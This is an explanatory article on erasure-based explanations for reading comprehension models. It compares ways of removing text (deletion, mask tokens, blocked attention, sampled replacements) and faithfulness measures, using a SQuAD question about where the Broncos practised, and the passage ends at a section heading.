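# Faithfulness of erasure-based explanations for reading comprehension models

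## What does it mean to explain a reading model by removing text?

A reading comprehension model is a neural network that answers a question from a passage of text. These models can contain hundreds of millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from these why the model gave a particular answer. Erasure is a way of finding out by removing part of the text, running the model again, and measuring how much the output changes. The more the output changes when a word is removed, the higher that word's score. Researchers call these scores attributions and usually display them as a heat map over the text.

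In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs. They trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in one circumstance and attributes any difference in the result to that circumstance. This condition is hard to meet with text, because cutting a word out of a sentence also changes the grammar, the length and the neighbours of other words. The output may then change because the model lost information it was using, or because the sentence is now broken.

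### How a span-selecting model answers

In extractive question answering, the answer has to be a run of words from the passage, called the answer span. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built a widely used dataset for this task, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), with 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote questions about a paragraph and highlighted the smallest stretch of it that answered each one. There are no answer choices, so a model has to pick from all the possible spans. The workers marked only the answers, so SQuAD has no record of which other words a reader needs to find them.

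The running example is a two-sentence SQuAD passage about two American football teams preparing for the Super Bowl. The Panthers trained at San Jose State's practice facility and stayed at the San Jose Marriott; the Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. The question is where the Broncos practised, and the correct span is "Stanford University". The passage also names three other places that a model could wrongly choose.

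A typical design is that of Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, a network that first learns to fill in missing words and then receives further training on a particular task. Question and passage go in together as one sequence, with a marker between them. The network turns each position $i$ into a vector $h_i$. Every position can draw on every other, so the vector for "Stanford" depends on the words of the question as well as on the rest of the passage. Training for question answering adds two more vectors, $a$ for starts and $b$ for ends, and the probability that the answer starts at position $i$ is

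$$P_{start}(i)=\frac{e^{a\cdot h_i}}{\sum_k e^{a\cdot h_k}}$$

with the sum running over the positions in the passage. The same formula with $b$ in place of $a$ gives $P_{end}(j)$. The model returns the span from $i$ to $j$, with $j$ no earlier than $i$, for which $a\cdot h_i+b\cdot h_j$ is largest. This amounts to picking the largest product $P_{start}(i)\times P_{end}(j)$, since the denominators are the same for every span. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, use that product directly in an older recurrent model, the Document Reader, which encodes the question separately.

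Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, ran the Document Reader on the Broncos question. The model found the right span, with a probability of 0.90 for one end and 0.89 for the other, a product of about 0.80. These probabilities show which span the model chose, but not whether it relied on "Broncos", on "practiced", or on something no human reader would look at.

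### Removing one word, or as many as possible

The simplest erasure procedure removes one word at a time. Write $x$ for the whole input, $x_{-i}$ for the input without word $i$, $y$ for the model's original answer and $f(y\mid x)$ for the probability of that answer. The leave-one-out score of word $i$ is

$$f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

The score is positive if removing the word made the answer less probable, and negative if it made the answer more probable. Some researchers subtract log-probabilities instead, which measures the change as a ratio, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.40 counts as much as a drop from 0.02 to 0.01.

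The procedure takes one run of the model per word, plus one for the untouched input. The Broncos passage has 29 words and the question has 9, so scoring every word takes 39 runs. Feng and colleagues use a faster approximation. They multiply each word's vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector, which gives all the scores from one forward and one backward pass. They report that in their experiments this method picked the same words for removal as the exhaustive one.

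For language models, the idea goes back to Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased single dimensions of word vectors, hidden units, and whole words, and scored each by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. They tested word erasure on sentiment, not question answering. In those tests, negative scores helped identify words that made the correct label less likely. For example, one negative review called a film flat but praised a "revelatory" performance, and erasing "revelatory" improved the model's prediction.

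Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. Checking every combination is infeasible for a long text, so they trained a second network to decide, word by word, what to remove from hotel reviews. The network earned a reward when the predicted rating changed, and the reward was larger when it had removed fewer words.

Later work mostly turned this search around and asked for the smallest set of words that *keeps* the decision. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, describe erasure in these terms: a set of words is irrelevant if it can go without affecting the prediction. Pushed to its limit, the definition gives a minimisation problem. With $x_R$ for the input reduced to the words in $R$, find

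$$\min_R |R| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{y'} f(y'\mid x_R)=y$$

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, use a threshold instead. Their "sufficient input subset" is a minimal set of words that keeps the model's score for the decision at or above a value $\tau$ when everything else is masked. They prefer this to searching for words whose removal flips the decision, arguing that such sets depend heavily on the remaining text and can be artefacts that are hard to interpret. In reading comprehension, however, searching for a minimal set of words to keep tends to reduce the input to little more than the answer. De Cao and colleagues call the underlying error hindsight bias.

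Finding an exact solution takes a lot of computation. The 38 words of the Broncos example have $2^{38}$ subsets, about 275 billion. To find exact solutions for a small sentiment classifier, De Cao and colleagues used only sentences of at most 25 words, which made up 54% of their data.

Carter and colleagues approximate by backward selection. They try removing each remaining word in turn, drop the one whose removal lowers the score least, and repeat until nothing is left. Then they restore words in reverse order until the score is back at $\tau$. For 38 words, the removals take 38 + 37 + … + 1 = 741 runs. They keep removing words after the score first falls below $\tau$ because it can recover. Removing any single word from the resulting set drops the score below $\tau$, but there may still be a smaller set that the procedure didn't find. Feng and colleagues use beam search, which follows several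 promising reductions at once.

So leave-one-out takes about $n$ runs, backward selection about $n^2/2$, and the exact search up to $2^n$. Leave-one-out and the exact search measure different things, so one is not a rough version of the other. Suppose two models both choose "Stanford University". One needs only "Broncos" or "practiced" in the same sentence, while the other needs both.

| | Either clue is enough | Both clues are necessary |
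|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each clue | zero | large |
| Smallest set of clues that keeps the answer | one of the two | both |
| Smallest set of clues whose removal changes the answer | both | one of the two |

For the "either" model, leave-one-out gives a score of zero to both words the model relies on, because either word alone is enough to support the decision. The search for a sufficient set finds only one of them. Carter and colleagues therefore mask the first set they find and search again, repeating this until the remaining text no longer supports the decision, which produces a collection of separate sets. For the "both" model, leave-one-out correctly gives both words large scores, but these look the same as the scores of two words that contribute independently.

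### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

A heat map that highlights "Broncos" and "practiced" looks right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this quality plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

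Jacovi and Goldberg rule out testing an explanation's faithfulness by its overlap with the words people highlight as important. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the workings of a model they do not understand, and if they understood it, they would not need the explanation. Their highlights show what a model *should* use, which may differ from what it does use.

In the Broncos passage, the words a human would highlight may differ from the words a model uses. Chen and colleagues' Document Reader receives flags showing whether each passage word also occurs in the question, either exactly or in its dictionary form. A model with such flags might find the answer by looking for a place name near "Broncos" and ignoring the verb. A human reader would still highlight the verb, because the passage also names the hotel where the Broncos stayed. Scoring explanations by their agreement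 with the human would therefore reward one that is wrong about the model and penalize an accurate one for exposing a shortcut that fails on questions about the hotel. De Cao and colleagues make the same point when they say they want explanations in order to find deficiencies, which are usually cases where the model does not behave like a person.

Showing that explanations help people does not show that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers that came with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions, even though the heat maps would not reflect how the model reached its answers.

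Erasure is attractive as a test because it uses the model's output and needs no human judge. But it assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption, and they report that the field relies on it without endorsing it themselves. The "either" model in the table violates it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that no explanation of a complicated network will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead of looking for counterexamples.

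### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual graded measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators have marked the evidence for each label. Let $r$ be the words that an explanation highlights and $x\setminus r$ the input without them. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x\setminus r)$$

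Sufficiency measures how much the predicted answer's probability falls when only the highlighted words are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when only those words are removed, so higher is better.

In this example, the Document Reader's probability of 0.80 for "Stanford University" is real, and the other probabilities are invented. Suppose an explanation highlights "Broncos", "practiced", "Stanford" and "University" in the passage. The question stays whole, and a placeholder replaces each removed word so that the passage keeps its length. The answer has probability 0.74 when only the four highlighted words are visible, and 0.15 when only those four are hidden. Sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06 and comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, both good.

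A poor explanation might highlight "Santa Clara Marriott". When the model sees only those words, its confidence in the right answer is 0.05, which gives a sufficiency of 0.75. Covering those words instead gives a confidence of 0.83 and a comprehensiveness of −0.03, because the model is slightly more confident without this rival answer than with the full passage.

The placeholder matters because deleting the four words outright would remove the answer from the passage. The answer's probability would then be zero, and comprehensiveness would be 0.80 for *any* explanation that included "Stanford University", whatever else the model had used. DeYoung and colleagues do not have this problem because their reading tasks are classification tasks. In MultiRC, for example, a dataset of questions that require several sentences of a passage, the model receives each candidate answer separately and labels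 it true or false.

Many methods score every word without selecting any, so someone has to decide how many words count as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top-scoring words as annotators marked on average in the dataset, or average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

In DeYoung and colleagues' results on MultiRC, methods that did well on plausibility did not necessarily do well on the erasure measures. They scored the words for the same model in several ways. Scores from attention weights (the weights by which the network mixes information from different positions) agreed best with the human highlights, at 0.244 on a measure where random scores got 0.186, but their comprehensiveness was only 0.036, against 0.029 for random scores. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs, agreed less well with people,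 at 0.208, but reached a comprehensiveness of 0.213. LIME may have an advantage here, since it also works by altering the input. DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question and offer the two erasure measures as a starting point.

### What a heat map leaves out

Covert and colleagues describe every removal-based method by three choices: how it removes inputs, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it turns the results into a score for each input. For a reading model, it is more useful to distinguish four choices. A finished heat map doesn't show which choices were made.

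The experimenter must choose how to remove text, whether by deleting a word, covering it with a placeholder, setting its vector to zero, or substituting other words and averaging the results. A passage with most of its words missing is also out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the model's training), so the probability of an answer may fall simply because the text is strange.

Erasure also requires choosing which output to track. Li and colleagues track the correct label and Feng and colleagues track the model's own prediction, which are the same unless the model is wrong. If the model had answered "San Jose State", tracking that span would help to explain the mistake, while tracking "Stanford University" would show which words helped or hindered the right answer. Neither method records where the lost probability went, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.30 gets the same score whether the probability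 moved to the Panthers' practice ground or to the Broncos' hotel.

Erasure methods also differ in what other text is present when they test a word. Leave-one-out removes "practiced" with everything else present, while a search for the smallest sufficient set may test it when hardly any other text is left. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that several of Covert and colleagues' 26 methods use, averages a word's contribution over all possible sets of other words. The question is part of this other text too. In their SQuAD experiments, Feng and colleagues shorten the question and leave the passage whole, whereas De Cao and colleagues let the search remove words from both.

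The last choice is the size of the removed units, which Covert and colleagues' scheme takes as given because it starts from an existing list of features. Removing each sentence of the Broncos passage in turn takes two runs beyond the original and can show that the answer depends on the second sentence, but not whether the team or the verb mattered. Removing each word in turn takes 29 extra runs and can separate the two, but it also produces unnatural text, such as a passage in which the Broncos practised at "University".

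## Does the way text is removed change the explanation?

The way text is removed does change the explanation, often by a lot. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) scored the same words for the same models in three ways: deleting each word, replacing it with an "unknown word" token, and replacing it with words that a language model proposed. If the removal method made no difference, the scores would correlate almost perfectly. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the scores from the language model's replacements had an average correlation of 0.60 with the deletion scores and 0.58 with the unknown-word scores. The figures were 0.52 and 0.47 for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and only 0.25 and 0.21 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

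### Five removal methods

Suppose a passage contains the sentence "The Broncos practiced at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott", and an experimenter wants to know how much the verb "practiced" contributes to the answer "Stanford University". Each method of removing the verb produces a different input.

| Removal method | What the model receives | Positions of later words |
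|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The Broncos at Stanford University …" | move up by one |
| Mask token | "The Broncos ▢ at Stanford University …" | unchanged |
| Zero vector | the sentence with a row of zeros as the verb's vector | unchanged |
| Blocked attention | the whole sentence, but no position can draw on the verb | unchanged |
| Sampled words | several sentences, such as "The Broncos trained at …" and "The Broncos stayed at …" | unchanged |

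Deleting the verb breaks the sentence and shifts every later word. BERT adds a code for each position to the word's vector, so "Stanford" enters the network with different numbers than before. The text around the cut may also split into different tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that models read. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) gives the shifted positions and new tokens as its reasons for not deleting.

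To show how broken sentences can affect the scores, Harbecke and Alt imagine a sentiment model that treats all ungrammatical text as negative. The model rates "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but removing "masterpiece" leaves "It's a", which it rates as negative. Removing many other words would have the same effect. Many words in a positive review would therefore get a high score and many in a negative review would get none, whether or not they express an opinion.

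Deletion can also leave fluent text with a new meaning. Deleting the sixteen words from "used" to "Broncos" in the passage leaves "The Panthers practiced at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott", which is false. A search that tries many combinations of words can produce such cases, and the model's output then reflects the new claim as well as the missing words.

Replacing a word with a mask token keeps the text's length and the positions of the other words, but the model needs to have learned what the token stands for. BERT sees the mask token while it learns to fill in missing words, but usually not when it is later trained on a particular task. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) therefore used the unknown-word token instead in their comparison in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. A placeholder also shows that a word is missing, and in "The Broncos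 ▢ at Stanford University" the grammar suggests that the word is a verb.

Researchers use the name "zero" for two different operations. Some set the word's vector to zeros, which corresponds to no word in the vocabulary. Kim and colleagues use the token numbered zero in BERT's vocabulary, a padding token that normally fills the end of short inputs. Either one is unusual in the middle of a sentence.

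*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) introduced blocked attention as a removal method. It sets every attention weight on the removed word to zero and rescales the other weights so that they still add up to 1. Removing word 19, for example, leaves a gap between words 18 and 20. The removed word still has a vector, so a span-selecting model could still select it as the answer unless the experimenter rules that out. If a model processes the passage first and then generates an answer, attention to the word has to be blocked while the passage is being processed too. Otherwise, the vectors for later words will already contain information from the removed word.

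Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues independently proposed replacing the word with plausible alternatives and averaging the results. Write $x_{i\to w}$ for the input with word $w$ in position $i$, and $p(w\mid x_{-i})$ for the probability that a language model gives to $w$ in that position. The output without word $i$ is then approximately

$$f(y\mid x_{-i})\approx\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{-i})\,f(y\mid x_{i\to w})$$

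and the score is the original probability minus this average. Both teams take the word probabilities from BERT, whose vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues save time by skipping candidates with a probability below 0.00001, and they compare log-odds instead of probabilities. Harbecke and Alt draw 100 samples for each word.

Inputs with sampled replacement words are mostly grammatical, but the new words add information. Harbecke and Alt's example is a negative review that reads "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". The word "forced" gets a high score only when sampled words replace it. Some samples, such as "cold", leave the review negative, but "warm" lowers the probability of the negative label to 0.0007 and "beautiful" lowers it to 0.00014. The score is high partly because these words add praise instead of just removing criticism.

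Replacing a word can add a false fact to the passage. A language model might well replace "Broncos" with "Panthers", since the Panthers appear in the previous sentence. The experiment then tests how the reading comprehension model responds to a passage in which the Panthers practiced at Stanford, when it was meant to test the effect of removing which team practiced there. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model can produce grammatical text that makes no sense for the task.

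### Words that a language model can guess

Sampling has a further problem with predictable words, which Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, describe. Let $q$ be the probability that the language model gives to the original word. A share $q$ of the average then comes from the unchanged input, where the output is the same as before. What is left of the score is

$$\sum_{w\neq x_i}p(w\mid x_{-i})\,\bigl[f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{i\to w})\bigr]\;\le\;(1-q)\,f(y\mid x)$$

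because the probabilities in the sum add up to $1-q$ and no difference can be larger than $f(y\mid x)$. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The score of "hot" therefore cannot exceed 0.0003 for any model, even one that relies on the word completely. When Pham and colleagues replaced the final layer of their classifier with random numbers, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero.

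On MultiRC, BERT guessed the removed word correctly about 65% of the time. Reading comprehension may make guessing easier because the question often repeats the words that matter. For example, a language model that sees both the question and the passage has a strong hint that the missing team is the Broncos.

Harbecke and Alt interpret their scores as the information a word adds for the model. By that measure, a score near zero for "hot" is correct, since "air balloons" already implies it. But a model may use a word to compute its answer even if it could have reached the same answer without it. In that case, the low score would mislead someone who wants to know which words the model used.

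Kim and colleagues reported that their method, which replaces words with samples from BERT's predictions, identified important words better than placeholders did. They tested this by replacing the highest-scoring words in the same way and measuring how fast the model's confidence fell. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for their method, 0.517 for the unknown-word token and 0.528 for padding. Pham and colleagues reproduced the result and then repeated the test with deletion. On the film reviews, sampling scored 0.492 and deletion 0.507 when the test used BERT's replacements, but sampling scored 0.473 and deletion 0.424 when the test deleted words. Each method did better when the test removed words the same way the method did. Pham and colleagues point out that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can have the same bias.

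They also measured how much each kind of removal lowered the accuracy of their MultiRC model, which started at 69.10%. Deleting a single token lowered it by 1.10 percentage points, replacing the token with a sampled one by 0.24, and deleting about half of the tokens, as LIME does, by 17.85. Unnatural text is therefore a much bigger concern for methods that remove many words at once, including searches for a minimal set and the sufficiency measure, than for leave-one-out scores on a long passage. Leave-one-out scores can still be distorted, because they also reflect shifts in probability too small to flip the answer and change accuracy, and most single-word scores in a long passage are small.

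### Lost information or strange input?

Kim and colleagues give an example of how a placeholder can inflate a score. A model rates "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with a probability of 0.979, which falls to 0.890 when a padding token replaces the second comma. The comma carries almost no information about the film, so the fall probably comes from the odd input. Across 500 explanations, words that annotators had tagged as neutral got an average score of 0.175 when padding replaced them and 0.053 when sampled words did. This evidence is limited, because a word that people consider neutral may still matter to the model, and sampling pushes the scores of predictable words towards zero anyway.

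*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes the general problem. When performance falls after inputs are removed, the fall alone does not show whether lost information or unfamiliar input caused it. The paper's remedy is to remove the inputs from the training data as well and retrain the model, so scoring explanations this way requires training a new model each time.

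Hase and colleagues think this objection is not strong enough. They argue that when an experimenter replaces some words and a trained model's output changes, there is no doubt that the replacement caused the change. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

Hase and colleagues' own objection is that these explanations convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. People expect a score to reflect how the model learned to treat a word as evidence. But a model learns nothing from its training data about inputs that never occur there, so its response to them depends largely on the random numbers it started from and on its prior, meaning the leanings built in by its design and training settings. Hase and colleagues call explanations based on such inputs socially misaligned, a term that Jacovi and Goldberg introduced.

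They illustrate this with a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Removing the only word and putting a mask token in its place always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which the model has never seen in this training. Suppose two such models, trained from different random starts, both rate "great" as positive with a probability of 0.95. If one gives the lone mask token 0.50 and the other gives it 0.90, the score of "great" is 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word. (These numbers are invented.)

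The two scores still accurately describe how each model responds to a mask token. They are misleading only if someone reads them as a measure of what the model learned about "great". Better removal methods can't eliminate chance from explanations entirely because, as Hase and colleagues note, random starts and training settings also affect how models handle ordinary inputs.

### Comparing the methods and training on incomplete text

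Hase and colleagues tested which removal methods produce the strangest inputs by removing 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measuring how much accuracy the models lost. Every method removed the same tokens, so the researchers attributed differences in accuracy to the method. They ran the comparison on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, which consists of film reviews, but not on question answering. For each dataset, they trained ten BERT models and ten models of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

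Blocked attention and the mask token did best. The largest gap between the better of the two and the third-best method ranged from 1.61 to 5.48 points, depending on the model and dataset. On SST-2, zero vectors did up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token with BERT, and deletion did up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention with RoBERTa. The mask token's good result is a little surprising given Kim and colleagues' reason for rejecting it. Perhaps BERT retains some of what it learned about the token in pretraining.

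Averaging over sampled words was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, but this comparison is hard to interpret. For the other methods, Hase and colleagues took the majority prediction over ten random selections of tokens to remove. For sampled words they used only one selection, to save computing time. Ten selections together leave far more of the text visible than one. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of how strange the altered text is. When a language model fills in 80% of a review, it may produce a fluent review with the opposite opinion, and a classifier that classifies it correctly will be marked wrong.

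Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training as a remedy. Each training batch contains the original inputs plus a copy of each that keeps the label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. They argue that an ideal model would learn to weigh the remaining evidence, taking into account that some is missing, rather than learn to guess when a copy has lost the words that justify its label.

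The training lowered accuracy only slightly, by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy fell from 74.16% to 73.76% on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage, and from 68.96% to 67.76% on MultiRC. In the SNLI comparison, the trained models were up to 22.9 points more accurate on incomplete text, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. Blocked attention still beat zero vectors by 2.23 points when 80% of the tokens were missing.

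The explanation scores changed much more than the accuracy did. For the two reading datasets, Hase and colleagues used blocked attention and removed words only from the passage, because the question determines what the model should do with the passage. Their best method was a search that starts from ten random sets of words and repeatedly swaps a visible word for a hidden one, keeping each swap that improves the score. The search was limited to 1,000 runs of the model. The table gives its results in percentage points, averaged over several amounts of removed text.

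| | Ordinary training | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, comprehensiveness | 72.78 | 47.80 |
| MultiRC, comprehensiveness | 39.95 | 26.96 |
| BoolQ, sufficiency | −1.17 | −3.52 |
| MultiRC, sufficiency | −10.17 | −9.77 |

The first BoolQ figure is an average fall of 72.78 points, which leaves the original answer with an average probability of at most 27.22%, since a probability cannot start above 100%. BoolQ has only two possible answers, so the opposite one ends up with an average probability of at least 72.78%. Losing the evidence should only leave the model unsure. Part of the swing may be legitimate, because the search selects the most damaging removals and can hide everything that supports "yes" while leaving whatever supports "no". But after counterfactual training, the same search with the same budget lowered the probability much less. Hase and colleagues conclude that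 unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find sets of words that push the model's confidence to an extreme.

The sufficiency figures barely changed. They are negative because the model was more confident with a well-chosen part of the passage than with all of it. Confidence can rise when text is missing, as it does for some drastically shortened questions, although Kim and colleagues assume that strange inputs lower it. On SNLI, however, sufficiency got worse, from −1.65 to 14.16, so the effect of the training depends on the task.

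### Is it still the same model?

Hase and colleagues object to Hooker and colleagues' approach because training on the altered inputs produces a different model. The remedy Hase and colleagues propose also produces a different model. A developer who trains a model this way and then deploys it gets explanations of the deployed model, which is an advantage over methods that train a separate model only to evaluate explanations. But someone examining a model already in use would have to retrain it first, and the explanations would then describe the retrained version.

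The two versions can have similar accuracy and still work differently. Suppose the original model needs both "Broncos" and "practiced" to find the answer. Training on copies that often lack one of these words encourages the model to find the answer using only the other. Comprehensiveness for either word alone would then fall because the model had changed, so the lower score would be correct for the new model but not for the old one. The falls on BoolQ and MultiRC could come from this change, from better measurement, or from both. Hase and colleagues' argument also implies that models from different random starts should give more similar explanations after the training, which average scores do not test directly.

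The altered copies used in training do not quite match the inputs that explanations produce, because training removes words at random while a search selects them. Matching the two would require running the explanation method during training, with up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. Hase and colleagues tried a limited version, using real explanations only at the end of training, and found that the scores sometimes resembled those of ordinary models. They do not claim to have eliminated the influence of random starts and priors.

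In extractive question answering, erasing words from the passage can remove the answer itself, which doesn't happen in yes/no tasks because "yes" and "no" are always possible answers. If a copy of the passage keeps 20% of the words at random, a two-word answer such as "Stanford University" remains intact only about 4% of the time. Anyone adapting the method to SQuAD would have to decide what the model should learn to answer in the other 96% of cases.

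### Allowing only removals the model was trained for

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this concern into their definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a set of interventions, such as replacing any one token with a mask, and a tolerance $\xi$. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effects of the interventions to within $\xi$.
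- Validity: the model's training included, or explicitly prepared it for, the altered inputs.

By this standard, leave-one-out scores from an ordinary model with an arbitrary placeholder are not faithful, even if they are measured carefully. Madsen and colleagues count zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks as such placeholders. A valid removal method does not guarantee faithfulness either. A leave-one-out score trivially matches the effect of the removal that produced it, but it may not predict the effect of larger removals. If a model needs only one of two clues, each clue has a score of zero, which wrongly predicts that removing both will have no effect.

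The team works at Guide Labs, which built an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to meet its own definition. The model is trained to reconstruct text in which mask tokens hide a random share of the tokens, from none to all, so an input with missing words resembles its training data. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

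They describe the mask as a learned sign for "no information at this position". But training rewards the model for working out what the mask hides. Given "The Broncos ▢ at Stanford University", a model that is good at filling gaps might infer the verb and answer as before, which would give "practiced" a low score. The problem with guessable words could then recur inside the model being explained. The validity condition does not exclude this, because it requires only that the altered input be familiar.

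### Removal methods in current language models

Most language models learn by predicting the next token, and Madsen and colleagues note that this usually involves no masking. Researchers still remove text from these models' inputs, but they use different methods. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* blocks attention. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token to avoid the out-of-distribution signals that zeros and average values can create. A mask token avoids this problem only if the model has learned what the token means.

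*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing explanation methods under identical removals, because the results depend on the removal method. This makes the comparison fairer, but Pham and colleagues' reversal shows that a shared test still favours whichever explanation removes words in the same way as the test. A safer check is to repeat the comparison with a different removal method and see whether the ranking holds.

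*Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which proposes several attribution methods, tests whether its results depend on how tokens are removed, using LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. The main test sets the vectors of removed tokens to zero, and a second run replaces the tokens with padding. In the second run, one of the new methods came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the ranking against older methods stayed the same on LLaMA and Qwen. The paper avoids using tokens that mark the start or end of a text as replacements, because they can attract a large share of the model's attention whatever the content. But Qwen uses the same token for padding and the end of a text, so the second run may not avoid this problem for that model. The results are also averages over many passages, and two removal methods can agree on which explanation method is best while still highlighting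 different words in the same passage.

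## What happens when words are removed from the question?

When an experimenter removes words only from the question, the passage stays whole, so the model can still select the answer. Feng and colleagues rely on this in a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the question word with the lowest importance score for as long as the model selects exactly the same span. If the scores are a good guide, the remaining words should be the ones the answer depends on.

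The model must still predict the same answer span after words are removed, whether or not that span is correct. Accuracy is therefore the same on the reduced questions as on the full ones, and the interesting results are how short the questions get and how confident the model remains.

### Searching for the shortest question

Input reduction rescores the remaining words after each deletion. For a nine-word question, exact leave-one-out scores would take up to 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 runs of the model. Feng and colleagues' gradient shortcut needs only one forward and one backward pass per round. It uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of replacing a word's vector with zeros, whereas input reduction deletes the word. In their experiments, this difference did not change which words were removed.

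Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can miss a shorter question, so Feng and colleagues added a beam search. At each step, the search tries deleting each of the $k$ lowest-scoring words and keeps several of the shortened versions for the next step. They capped $k$ at five because larger beams gave similar results. For a question of $L$ words, $k$ is $\max(1,\min(5,L-3))$, so once four words are left, the search can delete only the lowest-scoring one.

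The reduced SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words with Chen and colleagues' Document Reader. One question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

People, unlike the model, did much worse with the reduced questions. Feng and colleagues took 200 questions that the model had answered correctly and gave one group of crowdworkers the full versions and another the reduced versions. F1, a score out of 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 80.58 on the full questions and 31.72 on the reduced ones. Other workers saw each reduced question beside a random selection of the same number of words from the original, and they preferred the reduced one only 53.70% of the time.

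### The Broncos question, word by word

Feng and colleagues give the whole reduction path for the question about where the Broncos practised. The model selects "Stanford University" on every line.

| Question | Start probability | End probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
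| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The procedure first removes "Broncos". A person can then no longer tell which team the question is about, and the passage names a practice ground for each. The model's confidence does not fall until "Where" is removed five deletions later. Even then, the procedure accepts the shorter question because it only requires the same span to remain the top prediction. With a threshold on the probability, as in Carter and colleagues' method, the reduction would have stopped one line earlier, at a question that makes no more sense than the shorter one.

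### Is the explanation wrong, or the model?

Feng and colleagues argue that a heat map that leaves "Broncos" blank has not failed as an explanation, even though it looks broken, and the table supports them. Removing "Broncos" changes the product from 0.80 to 0.81, so the word's leave-one-out score is about −0.01. This low score correctly reflects how the model responds to the deletion, and it shows that the model can do without a word that a person needs. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the heat map is implausible but may well be faithful.

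This defence of leave-one-out covers only the first deletion. If a model becomes unreasonably confident only after several words are removed, every score computed on the full question can still look sensible. Feng and colleagues see input reduction as a stress test for such cases.

A score near zero also doesn't show whether the model ignored "Broncos" or had a second clue that made the name unnecessary. The verb remains in the last line, and the passage contains the phrase "practiced at Stanford University", whereas the Panthers "used" a practice facility. A model could use the team's name when it is present and still find the answer without it by matching the verb. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the question, rather than deleting it, would help to separate the two cases, because a model that uses the name should then move towards San Jose State.

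### How much of the question do models need?

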